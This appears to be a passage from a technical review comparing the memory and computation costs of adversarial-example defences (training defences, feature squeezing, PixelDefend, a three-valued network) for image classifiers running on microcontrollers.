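|---|---|---|
| The four training defences | No change | No change |
| Feature squeezing | A few rows of the image | One filter, then one run of the network |
| PixelDefend | More than 2 MB of weights in int-8 | Repeated runs of a second network |
| Three-valued network | 410 KB, against 96 KB for ResNet-8 | One run of a larger network |

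Feature squeezing takes little computation on small images. A median filter with a two-by-two window reads about 12,000 values for a CIFAR-10 image, while ResNet-8 takes 12.5 million multiplications. A six-by-six window on a visual wake words image reads about a million values and must also sort them. Costa and Pinto say that squeezing suits only microcontrollers with a signal processor or floating-point unit. But a median needs only integer comparisons, so a simpler chip could probably run it, though more slowly.

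PixelDefend does not fit on a typical microcontroller with 1 MB of flash. The three-valued network does, but it would not fit on a chip with 256 kB. Zakariyya and colleagues also list a three-valued MobileNetV2 at 102 KB, down from 8,796 KB, with 85.23% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they left its resistance to attacks for future work. Replacing 32-bit weights with three-valued ones shrinks a network by a factor of about 20 at most, so quantization alone cannot explain the 86-fold reduction.

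Costa and Pinto recommend combining PGD or Sinkhorn training with feature squeezing on chips that can run the filter quickly. They did not test the combination. Each defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and the two losses might add up.
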